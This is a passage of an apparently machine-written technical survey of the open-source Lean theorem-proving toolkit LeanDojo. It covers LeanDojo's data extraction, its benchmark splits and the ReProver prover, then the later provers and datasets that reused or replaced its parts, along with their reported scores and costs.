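# How LeanDojo influenced later open-source theorem provers and datasets

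## What LeanDojo released in 2023

LeanDojo is a set of open tools, datasets and models for training AI systems to prove theorems in Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a person or a program writes a proof as code and the computer checks every step. Kaiyu Yang, then a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, released LeanDojo in June 2023 with colleagues from Caltech, NVIDIA and three other American universities. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope et al., 2023) described four components that other researchers could use separately: a program that extracts training data from Lean code, an interface through which a model can try out proof steps, a benchmark of roughly 100,000 theorems, and ReProver, a baseline prover trained on that benchmark.

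### A small proof in Lean

The paper's running example is a proof that gcd n n = n, meaning that the greatest common divisor of a natural number and itself is that number. Lean's library defines gcd by Euclid's algorithm. If the first argument is 0, the result is the second argument. Otherwise, gcd (x + 1) y equals gcd (y % (x + 1)) (x + 1), where % is the remainder after division.

The human proof consists of five commands, which Lean users call tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, meaning the goals still to be proved together with the hypotheses available. In slides for a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Yang (2023), in *LeanDojo*, wrote the states out:

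| Tactic | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|
| (start) | gcd n n = n |
| cases n | gcd 0 0 = 0, and gcd (k + 1) (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| unfold gcd | gcd (k + 1) (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| unfold gcd | gcd ((k + 1) % (k + 1)) (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| rewrite mod_self | gcd 0 (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| apply gcd_zero_left | nothing |

The first tactic splits the problem into the case where n is zero and the case where n is one more than some k. Unfolding the definition of gcd finishes the zero case and rewrites the goal in the other. The last two tactics name premises, which are existing lemmas or definitions. Here, mod_self states that n % n = 0, and gcd_zero_left states that gcd 0 x = x.

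This example shows two difficulties for machine learning. First, the source file contains only the left-hand column. A human sees the right-hand column in the editor, but a model that reads the file does not. Second, whoever writes the proof has to think of mod_self, which is in a different file of a very large library. Researchers call this task premise selection. Most human-written Lean proofs come from Mathlib, the community's mathematics library, which contains well over 100,000 premises.

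### Why nobody could build on the earlier provers

Language models were writing Lean tactics before 2023. Yang and colleagues counted three such provers for Lean, all from industry: PACT, by Han and colleagues; a system by Polu and colleagues at OpenAI, which kept learning from the proofs it found; and HyperTree Proof Search, by Lample and colleagues at Meta. All three depended on private code and private pretraining data, so outside groups could not rerun them with reasonable effort.

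The remaining option, testing ReProver under the older systems' conditions and comparing it with their published scores, also failed. The older systems used a version of Mathlib from before March 2022, which LeanDojo cannot process, and their dataset recorded no premises. Lample and colleagues had also trained on an unpublished synthetic dataset and interacted with Lean through an unpublished tool. All three groups trained their models on auxiliary tasks that, by the paper's estimate, raise the data and computing needs about tenfold. The 2023 paper therefore lists a few scores side by side but contains no head-to-head comparison between ReProver and its predecessors in Lean.

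Yang put figures on the computing gap:

| Prover | Parameters | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | 837 million | 1,500 |
| Polu and colleagues | 774 million | 48,000 |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 600 million | 34,000 |
| ReProver | 517 million | 120 |

The ratio ranges from about 12 to 400. Part of the difference arises because ReProver starts from ByT5, a general-purpose text model that Google had already trained and published, and the 120 hours exclude Google's training. The two systems that used the most compute also went through rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model searches for proofs and then trains on the ones it finds, while ReProver only imitates human proofs. Still, a university group starting in 2023 did not have to repeat Google's training, so 120 hours is a fair estimate of the compute a newcomer needed for training.

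### Extracting the data

LeanDojo runs Lean over a whole code repository and records what the text alone does not show. The team calls this tracing. The output includes the syntax tree of every file, the imports between files, each tactic with the proof state before and after it, and, for each premise, its full name and the place where the library defines it. Here is one tactic from a theorem about angles, shortened from the dataset:

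| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Theorem | real.angle.to_real_pi_div_two |
| State before | ⊢ -π < π / 2 |
| Tactic | linarith [pi_pos] |
| State after | no goals |
| Premise, full name | real.pi_pos |
| Premise defined in | trigonometric/basic.lean, line 122, column 7 |

The tactic linarith settles simple inequalities, and pi_pos supplies the fact that π is positive.

The last two rows were new. Lean programmers nearly always use short names such as pi_pos, and several definitions can share a short name. Lean works out which one the programmer meant during a stage called elaboration, before the final check. For Lean 3, Yang and colleagues patched Lean itself to log the input and output of this stage. They use the patched version only for extraction and an unpatched Lean for checking, so a mistake in the patch could spoil some data but could not make the checker accept a false proof.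 The older extraction tool, LeanStep, relied on a custom parser, worked only on Mathlib and recorded no premises.

Tracing is slow but has to happen only once. According to LeanDojo's *User Guide*, tracing Mathlib takes about an hour with 32 processors and at least 32 GB of memory, and the team hosts traces of some repositories, which the software downloads automatically.

The June release could extract premises only from Lean 3, which was awkward because the Lean community was then finishing moving Mathlib to the incompatible Lean 4. Less than two months later, in August, Yang (2023) announced in *Releasing LeanDojo*, on the Lean community's chat forum, that a new version by the student Peiyang Song could also extract premises from Lean 4.

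### Running tactics from outside Lean

LeanDojo also lets a prover try out tactics through an interface with two main functions. `initialize(theorem)` returns the starting proof state, and `run_tac(state, tactic)` runs one tactic on a state and returns the next state, or an error if the tactic fails or takes too long. For the gcd theorem, `initialize` returns the goal `gcd n n = n`, and running `cases n` on it returns the two goals in the second row of the first table. The prover can go back to any earlier state and try something else, as search algorithms need to do.

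The only mature open tool of this kind before LeanDojo was lean-gym, which Polu and colleagues had published with their prover. It had a serious fault that made it reject some correct proofs. Lean groups names into namespaces, much as folders group files, and its library contains both buffer.read and monad_reader.read. If a theorem is inside the namespace "buffer", its proof can use the bare name "read", which Lean resolves to buffer.read. But lean-gym rebuilt each theorem's surroundings from scratch and only opened the namespace, which makes its names available without giving them priority. Lean then resolved "read" to monad_reader.read, the next tactic failed, and lean-gym rejected the proof.

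Yang and colleagues measured how often LeanDojo and an older tool, lean-gym, rejected correct proofs. They ran both tools on every tactic-style proof from one version of Mathlib that both supported. Of these proofs, lean-gym rejected 21.1% and LeanDojo rejected 1.4%, all of which lean-gym also rejected. An error rate as high as lean-gym's lowers a prover's measured score. It does more harm in reinforcement learning, where the model would be penalized for correct proofs.

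LeanDojo reuses some of lean-gym's code but avoids reconstructing a proof's surroundings. It replaces the human proof, in its original place in the file, with a special tactic that reads commands from an outside program and reports the results, so the surroundings are already correct. LeanDojo's *Limitations and Caveats* documents two remaining limits. The 1.4% error rate applies only to Lean 3, because the team did not repeat the count for Lean 4. The interface also handles only proofs made of tactics, although Lean allows proofs written as a single expression or as a mixture of the two.

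### The benchmark and its two splits

LeanDojo Benchmark, the Lean 3 dataset, contains 98,734 theorems with their proofs, from 3,384 files. The proofs use 217,776 tactics, of which 129,243 name at least one premise, and the dataset also includes the definitions of 130,262 premises. LeanDojo Benchmark 4, the Lean 4 version, has 102,514 theorems, 213,067 tactics and 152,695 premises. Each dataset sets aside 2,000 theorems for validation and 2,000 for testing. These counts come from the paper and describe Mathlib as of October 2023. The team kept re-releasing the data, and *LeanDojo Benchmark 4* (2024) had reached its tenth version by July 2024. Two later papers that report scores on "LeanDojo Benchmark 4" may therefore not have used the same theorems.

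Earlier work had chosen test theorems at random. This can put near-identical lemmas in both the training and test sets, because Mathlib's contributors tend to write such lemmas in families. The LeanDojo paper gives an example of two lemmas about conjugates of quaternions, a kind of four-dimensional number. One concerns conj(conj(a) · b) and the other conj(a · conj(b)), and both have the same one-line proof, a rewrite with the premises conj_mul and conj_conj. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can prove the test lemma by repeating a memorized proof.

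The second split, called novel_premises, prevents this by requiring every test proof to use at least one premise that no training proof uses. The two quaternion lemmas use the same premises, so if one is in the training set, the other must be too.

Lean users noticed side effects of this rule within weeks, in the forum thread under Yang's announcement. Morrison worried that it would favour obscure theorems, since interesting ones tend to involve premises that turn up everywhere. Yang answered that a new premise may occur in many theorems as long as all of them are in the test set. The mathematician Heather Macbeth found that the test theorems came from 449 of about 3,000 files, including nearly all of those in the folder on convex sets but none from the folder on normed spaces. Yang agreed that the rule probably encourages whole subjects to land on one side of the split. Jason Rute, who had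 worked on PACT, noted that a proof that consists of a powerful automatic tactic and names no premise can never enter the test set. Rute thought this was a big reason why the split is so much harder.

### How ReProver works

ReProver's retriever picks premises that look useful for the current proof state, and its generator reads those premises together with the state and writes the next tactic.

The retriever is the encoder half of ByT5, which reads text byte by byte and so has no trouble with Lean's many mathematical symbols. It turns a proof state s into a vector f(s) and a premise p into a vector f(p), and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

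$$\mathrm{sim}(s,p)=\frac{f(s)\cdot f(p)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert\,\lVert f(p)\rVert}$$

The premise vectors can be computed once and stored, after which each new state costs a single pass through the network.

For training, each state comes with one premise that the human proof really used and three that it did not. The states are processed eight at a time and share their premises, so the model compares every state with 32 of them. The loss is the sum of squared differences

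$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i,j}\bigl(l_{ij}-\mathrm{sim}(s_i,p_j)\bigr)^2,$$

where the label l is 1 if the premise belongs to the state and 0 if it does not. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others towards a right angle.

So far, this is a standard method for document search. Yang and colleagues made two changes to it, both of which depend on the traced data. First, the retriever searches only accessible premises, meaning those defined earlier in the same file or imported from another. On average, 33,160 of the 130,262 premises are accessible. Second, because the retriever kept confusing the right premise with others in the same file when it was trained on purely random wrong premises, one of the three wrong premises in each training example now comes from that file, which forces the model to learn finer distinctions.

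Both changes improve retrieval. On the random split, the ten highest-ranked premises include 38.4% of those the human proof used. The figure falls to 36.2% if the retriever searches the whole library and to 33.1% without the same-file examples. BM25, a classical keyword method, reaches 17.2%.

The generator is a full ByT5 model with 299 million parameters. It receives the retrieved premises followed by the proof state. The retriever supplies 100 premises, but only 10 to 15 fit within the input limit of 2,300 tokens. In the instructions for ReProver's code, Yang and colleagues demonstrate the released Lean 4 models on the gcd theorem. Without premises, the generator's first suggestion is to rewrite with the rule that gcd a b = gcd b a, which leaves gcd n n unchanged. With two hand-picked premises, the definition of gcd and mod_self, placed before the state, its first suggestion is "cases n",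 the first step in the human proof.

ReProver uses best-first search to find a whole proof. The generator proposes 64 tactics for a state, each with a log-probability, and LeanDojo runs them. The search then moves to the unexplored state whose path from the start has the highest total log-probability, and the process repeats until no goals remain or ten minutes have passed. The paper reports Pass@1, which here means one such search per theorem.

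The June announcement called ReProver the first prover based on a language model to use retrieval for premises. Junyan Xu objected in the same forum thread that Magnushammer, a system for the proof assistant Isabelle, already combined a language model with premise retrieval. Yang conceded that the wording could mislead. Magnushammer passes the retrieved premises to a conventional automatic prover, whereas ReProver passes them to its language model, and the final paper narrows the claim accordingly.

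### Scores and the cost of testing

The table gives the percentage of test theorems proved. Yang and colleagues ran two outside baselines on Lean 3 only. One was tidy, a Mathlib tactic that applies fixed heuristics without machine learning. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4, which suggested tactics without special training.

| Method | Lean 3, random | Lean 3, novel_premises | Lean 4, random | Lean 4, novel_premises |
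|---|---|---|---|---|
| tidy | 23.8 | 5.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 29.0 | 7.4 | – | – |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6 | 23.2 | 44.5 | 16.2 |
| ReProver | 51.2 | 26.3 | 48.6 | 19.9 |

Retrieval adds a consistent but modest 3.1 to 4.1 percentage points, or roughly 60 to 80 theorems out of 2,000. In relative terms, the gain is larger on novel_premises, where the model cannot have memorized every premise used in the human proofs, than on the random split. In percentage points, the gain is slightly smaller on novel_premises in both versions of Lean. A prover without retrieval can still succeed on these theorems by finding a proof that doesn't use the new premise.

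The drop in scores from the random split to the novel_premises split is far larger than the effect of retrieval, and the paper attributes the high scores on the random split largely to memorization. But tidy, which has no training data to memorize, also falls from 23.8% to 5.3%, so a good part of the drop must come from the novel_premises theorems being harder to automate, as Rute suspected. The novel_premises split is still the better test of generalization, but the gap between the two splits does not measure memorization.

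On miniF2F, a set of formalized problems mostly from school competitions, ReProver proved 26.5% of the test half. Polu and colleagues, using a different tool to interact with Lean, had reported 25.9% before reinforcement learning and 29.6% after it. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate textbook exercises, ReProver proved 48 of 349 theorems, and only three of those proofs needed retrieval. Thirty-nine of the 48 theorems had no earlier Lean proof, and the new proofs helped ProofNet's maintainers find and fix mistakes in the statements of seven theorems.

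Training the prover took five days on one NVIDIA A100, or 120 GPU hours. Evaluating it took two days on eight V100s, or about 384 GPU hours, roughly three times as many. The V100 is an older and slower chip, so the difference in actual computation is smaller than the difference in GPU hours. A single run over the miniF2F test set took a day. Lample and colleagues had reported results with 64 attempts per theorem, but Yang and colleagues wrote that they lacked the computing resources to do the same. The "one GPU week" in the paper's abstract covers only training, and a group that wants to compare several search methods has to repeat the evaluation for each one.

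LeanDojo's code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including companies, modify and redistribute it if they keep the licence notice. The datasets are under CC BY 2.0, which requires attribution, and the Lean and Mathlib code they are drawn from is under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The trained models are free to download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and run with two common Python libraries, without the rest of LeanDojo. In 2023 a research group could download a working Lean prover together with the data and code to retrain it, which none of the three earlier systems had allowed. The maintainers have since deprecated LeanDojo's original library in favour of a successor.

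## First adopters at CMU and InternLM, 2024

In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, home of the InternLM family of open language models, built new provers from parts of LeanDojo. At CMU, *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun et al., 2024) trained a model to write some reasoning before each tactic. In Shanghai, *LEAN-GitHub* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) collected proofs from Lean projects across GitHub and used them to train a prover called InternLM2-StepProver. In October, *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang et al., 2024) presented its successor. A second CMU team took only LeanDojo's premise retriever for *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) and used other tools for extraction and for running Lean.

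| Project | Reused from LeanDojo | Cited for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-STaR | Training data, test theorems | ReProver's score |
| LEAN-GitHub and InternLM2-StepProver | Extraction code, Mathlib training data, Lean 4 version of miniF2F | ReProver's scores |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Lean 4 version of miniF2F, and Mathlib data through its predecessor | ReProver's scores |
| miniCTX | Premise retriever | The benchmark's design |

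These projects all started from larger language models rather than building on ReProver's tactic generator. Later provers have far surpassed their 2024 scores, and *Ax-Prover* (October 2025) described miniF2F as saturated.

### Lean-STaR: reasoning added to LeanDojo's proofs

LeanDojo recovers the proof states that a Lean file leaves out, but not the author's reasons for choosing a tactic, because nobody wrote them down. Lin and colleagues wanted to train a model on this reasoning.

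Lean-STaR starts by fine-tuning InternLM2-Math-base, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 231,240 examples from the ninth version of LeanDojo Benchmark 4. Each example pairs a proof state with the tactic a human wrote next. This is ReProver's training task without the retrieved premises.

The reasoning had to come from somewhere else. GPT-4 did poorly when it had to reason its way to a tactic unaided, so the team gave it both the proof state and the human tactic and asked for the reasoning that connects them. They call this retrospective rationale generation. In one example, the goal is

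¬(n ≠ 0 ∧ a ≠ 0) ↔ n = 0 ∨ a = 0

and the human tactic simplifies it with three lemmas about negation. GPT-4's "thought" explains that denying a conjunction amounts to asserting that at least one of its parts is false. The prompt told GPT-4 to start from the goal and not to mention the tactic or its lemmas. This matters because the trained model has to write its thought before it has a tactic. GPT-4 produced 52,438 thoughts for steps in 17,256 proofs, and the team fine-tuned the model to write a thought and then a tactic.

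The team then used expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own successful proofs. The model attempted theorems from LeanDojo Benchmark 4 up to 32 times each, with at most five tactics per attempt and a minute per theorem. The team kept up to three proofs of each theorem that Lean accepted, thoughts included, which gave 32,231 new training steps. A second round added 19,324. Lean checks only the tactics, so a faulty thought can be kept if the tactic after it works. The paper shows a thought with a calculation error that didn't affect the proof, because a Lean tactic did the actual calculation.

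The first round took about four days on eight A100s, or 768 GPU hours, not counting the GPT-4 calls. That is more than six times the GPU time Yang and colleagues used to train ReProver.

The table gives the percentage of theorems proved with 32 samples each. The LeanDojo column covers a random 320 of the 2,000 test theorems in the novel_premises split.

| Training stage | LeanDojo, novel_premises | miniF2F test |
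|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.7 | 28.7 |
| After LeanDojo's states and tactics | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| After GPT-4's thoughts | 35.6 | 32.8 |
| After one round of expert iteration | 38.4 | 34.0 |
| After two rounds | 39.4 | 34.8 |

Fine-tuning on LeanDojo's examples alone added less than one percentage point in either column, or about three LeanDojo theorems and two miniF2F problems. The base model had already seen a lot of Lean code. LeanDojo's data was more useful as a source of proofs for GPT-4 to annotate and theorems for the model to practise on. Most of the later improvement came from the thoughts themselves. A round of expert iteration without them reached 30.7% on miniF2F, compared with 34.0% with them.

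Mathlib's proofs are public, so the novel_premises test proofs may also have been in the data InternLM's developers used for pretraining, which the split cannot prevent. The score of 39.4% is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle premises absent from its training data. The rise from 30.6% is more informative because both figures come from the same base model.

Lin and colleagues had to give up ReProver's best-first search. They suspect that log-probabilities become an unreliable guide once the output contains ordinary English. On miniF2F, the model trained on GPT-4's thoughts scored 25.4% with best-first search and 32.8% with sampling, in which the model makes 32 separate attempts at a theorem. Each attempt follows a single line of tactics, discarding any that Lean rejects and generating at most 50 tactics in total.

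When the InternLM team released a stronger model, InternLM2-Math-plus, the CMU group repeated its experiment on that model with 140,000 thoughts and reached 46.3% on miniF2F with 64 samples. Wu and colleagues at InternLM later listed that score in their papers but did not name Lean-STaR's data among their training sources. Both groups used LeanDojo's Mathlib data.

### LEAN-GitHub: a rebuilt extractor

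LeanDojo relies on Mathlib's maintainers to keep their library in working order. Most other Lean code is less well maintained. Wu and colleagues found 237 GitHub repositories that seemed to contain Lean 4 theorems and discarded 90 that used outdated versions of the language. Only 61 of the remaining 147 compiled without changes.

Lake, Lean's standard build tool, was part of the trouble. If one part of a project fails to compile, Lake reports the whole build as failed. It also ignores isolated files, which mathematicians often write inside an otherwise empty project. Wu and colleagues bypassed Lake with a script that works out which files import which and calls the underlying compiler directly on many files at once.

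They built their extraction code by restructuring LeanDojo's, which they criticized on three points. It needs the entire project to compile before it extracts anything, which they considered unnecessary. It depends on a network connection, which slowed them down. It also combines extraction with the interface for running tactics, which causes redundant computation when someone only wants the data. The paper also describes earlier extraction work as restricted to Mathlib. That is fair for the published Lean 4 datasets, but LeanDojo's software accepts other Lean repositories that build.

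The new extractor succeeded on 6,352 of 8,639 files. Many of the theorems had no usable tactic proofs, and the final dataset contains 28,597 theorems with 218,866 tactics. LeanDojo Benchmark 4 had slightly fewer tactics in October 2023, so LEAN-GitHub roughly doubled the number of open, human-written Lean 4 proof steps.

To train InternLM2-StepProver, Wu and colleagues combined this dataset with LeanDojo's Mathlib data and a much larger private collection of synthetic theorems. The prover receives the theorem's name and the current proof state and writes the next tactic. Like Lean-STaR, it makes no use of LeanDojo's premise records. The team also trained versions on subsets of the data and tested each with a single search per theorem:

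| Training data | Tokens (billions) | miniF2F test (%) | ProofNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.131 | 37.3 | 15.1 |
| Mathlib and LEAN-GitHub | 0.269 | 41.0 | 16.2 |
| Mathlib and synthetic theorems | 1.286 | 46.7 | 17.0 |
| All three | 1.424 | 48.8 | 18.1 |

The GitHub data helped in every comparison, but on miniF2F the synthetic theorems helped far more. With 64 attempts per theorem, the full model reached 54.5%, against 53.2% without the GitHub data, a difference of three problems. In the same paper, the starting model, InternLM2-Math-plus, scores 43.4% before any of this fine-tuning, compared with 37.3% for the version trained on Mathlib alone. The search settings may have differed, but these results give no evidence that Mathlib proofs alone make a strong competition prover.

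Fine-tuning took six hours on 32 A100s, or 192 GPU hours, compared with 120 for ReProver, but InternLM2-Math-plus had already gone through continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens of mathematical text and formal proofs. Yang and colleagues had deliberately avoided this kind of specialized pretraining. Fine-tuning went through the 1.424 billion tokens twice. At the same rate per token, the continued pretraining would have taken around 13,000 GPU hours, which a group that downloaded the finished model did not have to repeat.

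### The Lean 4 version of miniF2F

miniF2F's Lean problems were originally in Lean 3, so provers trained on Lean 4 data needed a translation. The LeanDojo project released one, and both InternLM provers used it. The translation was less conspicuous than LeanDojo's benchmark or ReProver, but the InternLM team's main scores depend on it.

The InternLM team adapted the translation to Lean 4.7.0 for InternLM2-StepProver, and for InternLM2.5-StepProver they also report correcting several mistakes in the formal statements. Such corrections can make an unprovable problem provable, so two papers that both report results on "miniF2F in Lean 4" may have tested slightly different problems.

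Wu and colleagues trained InternLM2.5-StepProver from its predecessor by expert iteration on Lean-Workbook-Plus, a set of about 82,000 problems that a model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. The prover tried to prove or disprove each statement and settled 17.0% of them. It reached 65.9% on miniF2F with 256 attempts per problem. The team also trained a critic model to judge which proof states were closest to completion. Best-first search by log-probability had mostly found very short proofs, averaging 1.66 lines, while search guided by the critic found proofs averaging 4.44 lines.

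The search used 21,364 CPU days, 98.5% of them on problems the prover never solved. The paper reports about one hour of GPU time for every eleven of CPU time, which implies about 47,000 GPU hours. That is close to the 48,000 that Yang attributed to OpenAI's prover, which predated LeanDojo. The models and proofs were now free to download, but repeating the work was as far beyond most university budgets as in 2022.

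### miniCTX: whole files instead of proof states

Hu and colleagues objected that Lean-STaR and the InternLM provers give the model the proof state and almost nothing else. People working on real Lean projects constantly define new objects and prove small lemmas about them. These are missing from the training data of any model trained before they were written, and the proof state shows only their names.

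Their example comes from a project to formalize the prime number theorem. One file defines a rectangle in the complex plane by two opposite corners, z and w. A first lemma states that swapping the corners gives the same rectangle, and its one-line proof unfolds the definition and applies a fact about intervals. The next lemma concerns the other two corners and has exactly the same proof, so a model given the file can simply copy the first one. Premise retrieval, as in ReProver, supplies relevant definitions and lemmas but leaves out earlier proofs, comments and notation.

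The miniCTX benchmark has 762 theorems, half of them for testing, from sources that include recent additions to Mathlib, a textbook, and a formalization of high-energy physics. Each theorem comes with all the code that precedes it in its file. Hu and colleagues also wanted to keep test proofs out of the models' pretraining data. They argue that LeanDojo's benchmark cannot do this because its theorems come from a public library that nearly every modern language model was trained on. They therefore chose recent theorems where they could and planned regular updates.

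They wrote ntp-toolkit to extract data, building on lean-training-data, Kim Morrison's set of programs written in Lean. They found Morrison's code the easiest to modify and the fastest of the Lean 4 extraction tools, though they call this anecdotal and give no timings. They ran proofs through a Python wrapper they wrote around the Lean REPL, a community tool that accepts Lean code and returns the resulting states or error messages. Unlike LeanDojo's interface, it can check a complete proof as well as a single tactic.

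The team ran ntp-toolkit on a 2023 copy of Mathlib, obtained 307,049 proof steps, and fine-tuned two versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model. One version received only the proof state as input, while the other also received up to 1,024 tokens of the surrounding file. The team also tested GPT-4o, which wrote whole proofs and had eight attempts at each theorem.

| Prover and input | miniF2F test (%) | miniCTX test (%) |
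|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, proof state only | 32.79 | 19.53 |
| Fine-tuned model, with file | 33.61 | 35.94 |
| Fine-tuned model, with file and retrieved premises | – | 30.21 |
| GPT-4o, theorem only | 13.52 | 11.72 |
| GPT-4o, with file | – | 27.08 |
| GPT-4o, with file and retrieved premises | – | 26.82 |

Access to the file nearly doubled the fine-tuned model's score on miniCTX but made almost no difference on miniF2F, whose problems do not depend on a surrounding project. It also made no difference on the long proofs of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, a formalization of recent research in combinatorics, where the fine-tuned model scored 5.56% with or without the file.

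Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the context from problems in one file about entropy. With imports, definitions and lemma statements, the fine-tuned model proved 27.1% of the theorems. With the earlier proofs as well, it proved 32.9%, which supports their argument that a list of useful premises is not enough.

The retrieved premises in the table come from LeanDojo's retriever, which picked the 20 most relevant definitions and lemmas from other files in the same project. On average, they made the fine-tuned model worse. But that model had trained on preceding code and not on lists of premises, whereas ReProver's generator learns with retrieved premises in its input. GPT-4o, which needed no such training, improved from 34.88% to 39.53% on theorems chosen for their heavy use of other files. Adding LeanDojo's retriever to a finished prover therefore helped sometimes, but the experiment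 provides little evidence about the value of training with retrieval from the start.

### ReProver as a baseline

ReProver appeared in most comparison tables of 2024, often with a score that needs a caveat. Yang and colleagues had measured its 26.5% on miniF2F in Lean 3, using a version of the problems that Meta maintained. Lean-STaR and both InternLM papers list that score, or a similar one, beside their own Lean 4 results. Lin and colleagues refused to compare Lean-STaR with provers for other proof assistants, arguing that differences in tactics and automation strongly affect the pass rate. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to comparisons between Lean 3 and Lean 4, which are incompatible and have separate libraries.

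Wu and colleagues compared ProofNet scores from two different versions of the benchmark. ReProver's 13.8% was 48 of 349 theorems in Lean 3, while InternLM2-StepProver's 18.1% was on a Lean 4 version that they describe as having 371 problems.

The *LEAN-GitHub* paper gives ReProver's miniF2F score as 25.0% and cites Yang and colleagues, but their paper reports 26.5%. The lower number almost certainly comes from *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (2023). Its authors, Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, built COPRA, a system in which GPT-4 proposes tactics and receives Lean's error messages. They ran ReProver themselves in Lean 3, with a ten-minute limit, and got 25.00%. The *LEAN-GitHub* table also includes two COPRA scores that match theirs. By October, the InternLM team had switched to 26.5%.

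The two measurements differ by only three or four problems out of 244. Neither paper explains the difference, but a time limit in minutes favours faster hardware, and the two groups may have used different copies of miniF2F. The difference hardly matters for InternLM2-StepProver, which scored 48.8% with a single search, but it matters more for COPRA. Thakur and colleagues reported that COPRA without retrieval outperformed ReProver by 26.63% to 25.00%. That lead disappears against the original 26.5%, although COPRA with retrieval is still ahead at 29.09%. Their rerun also independently supported ReProver's design, since ReProver's score fell to 22.13% without its retriever.

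One comparison from 2024 did keep the language and the problems the same. PutnamBench consists of formalized problems from the Putnam, a difficult North American mathematics competition for undergraduates. Its first version had 640 problems in Lean 4. *PutnamBench* (2024) reports that ReProver solved none under LeanDojo's standard search settings, with or without retrieval. GPT-4 and COPRA solved one each, InternLM2-StepProver solved five, and InternLM2.5-StepProver solved six. With so few problems solved, the results barely distinguished the systems. By January 2026, the best system had solved 668 of 672 problems, according to a leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

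## How later tools adapted, replaced and rebuilt LeanDojo, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several groups whose models build proofs one tactic at a time kept using LeanDojo's interface to Lean. Groups whose models write whole proofs mostly chose other software. Newer tools for step-by-step proving could also do things LeanDojo could not. Even the official successor, LeanDojo-v2, keeps LeanDojo's data extraction but uses a rival tool's interface to Lean.

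### Provers that run on LeanDojo

BFS-Prover, developed mainly at ByteDance, uses LeanDojo in two ways. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, ran every tactic through LeanDojo's interface and trained their first model on proofs that LeanDojo had extracted from Mathlib. Their best-first search is like ReProver's, with an optional correction for length. A state reached after L tactics gets the score

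$$\mathrm{score}(s_L)=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\log p(a_t\mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}},$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to tactic a in state s. With α = 0, this is ReProver's total log-probability. Every further tactic lowers that total, so the search favours short proofs. For example, two tactics with probability 0.5 each score −1.39, and four tactics with probability 0.6 each score −2.04. With α = 1 the scores become −0.69 and −0.51, and the longer path wins. Xin and colleagues kept α at 0 while they generated training data, so those searches ranked states as ReProver's do.

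BFS-Prover also learns from the errors that LeanDojo returns. When a search succeeded, Xin and colleagues paired tactics from the finished proof with tactics that had failed in the same state, and trained the model to prefer the successful ones. They ran 96 searches at once on each machine and reached 72.95% on miniF2F. BFS-Prover-V2 follows the same search implementation. It reached 95.08% with help from a separate planning model, according to *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025).

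Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, modified LeanDojo itself. Their tool, DoBeVi, is a stripped-down version for running searches:

| Change | Parts of LeanDojo |
|---|---|
| Kept | Syntax-tree extraction, which locates the theorem in its file; the custom tactic that takes commands from an outside program |
| Removed | Tracking of premises and dependencies; some start-up steps; secondary data processing |
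| Added | A unique identifier for each unfinished proof state; separate sessions for theorems running in parallel; recovery from timeouts and crashes; a picture of the search tree |

LeanDojo's main advance over earlier extraction tools had been its premise records, but Lai and colleagues did not need them because their model takes only the proof state as input. They cared more about recovering from slow tactics. A tactic that runs too long can leave Lean unable to accept further commands, so one bad suggestion could end a search that would otherwise have succeeded. DoBeVi saves the context before each tactic, and if the tactic exceeds 20 seconds, it restarts Lean and restores the context. The team also modelled its search set-up on ReProver's code and used BFS-Prover to generate training data. With one search per theorem, the resulting prover averaged 60.74% on miniF2F, compared with 55.49%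 for BFS-Prover in the team's own rerun.

In April 2026, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, were still using LeanDojo to train and test a prover for mathematical optimization. They used version 2.1.3, which is a release of the original library and not LeanDojo-v2. Starting from BFS-Prover-V2, they trained the model to avoid two kinds of tactic: those that Lean rejects, and those that Lean accepts but that lead nowhere within the search budget. One of their examples is the inequality

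$$\sum_i \left(u_i\log\frac{u_i}{v_i}-u_i+v_i\right)\ge 0$$

for positive u and v. Lean accepts a tactic that moves the v terms into a sum of their own, which is plainly positive. But the remaining sum can be negative. With a single term and u = v = 1, it equals −1, so a prover that tries to show that both parts are nonnegative cannot succeed. To learn this, the model needs a record of what happened after each tactic, which a program that only checks finished proofs does not provide.

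OptProver proved 55.25% of 400 optimization problems with 32 searches each, up from 32.00% for the model it started from. The best of three whole-proof models of similar size proved 19.75% with 256 attempts each, though a search and an attempt use different amounts of computing. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to the many specialized definitions in optimization proofs, since a step-by-step prover can unfold a definition and see the result before it chooses the next tactic.

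### Separating the goals in a proof by cases

LeanDojo's interface treats all the open goals as one proof state. This becomes a handicap when a proof splits into cases. Take the theorem that "p or q" implies "q or p", with a hypothesis h that says p ∨ q. One proof in Lean is:

```
cases h with
| inl hp => exact Or.inr hp
| inr hq => exact Or.inl hq
```

Splitting on h leaves two independent goals, proving q ∨ p from p and proving q ∨ p from q. LeanDojo puts both in a single state, and tactics normally act on the first goal, so the prover has to finish that goal before starting the second. Each different way of trying to prove the first goal also produces a new state with its own copy of the second.

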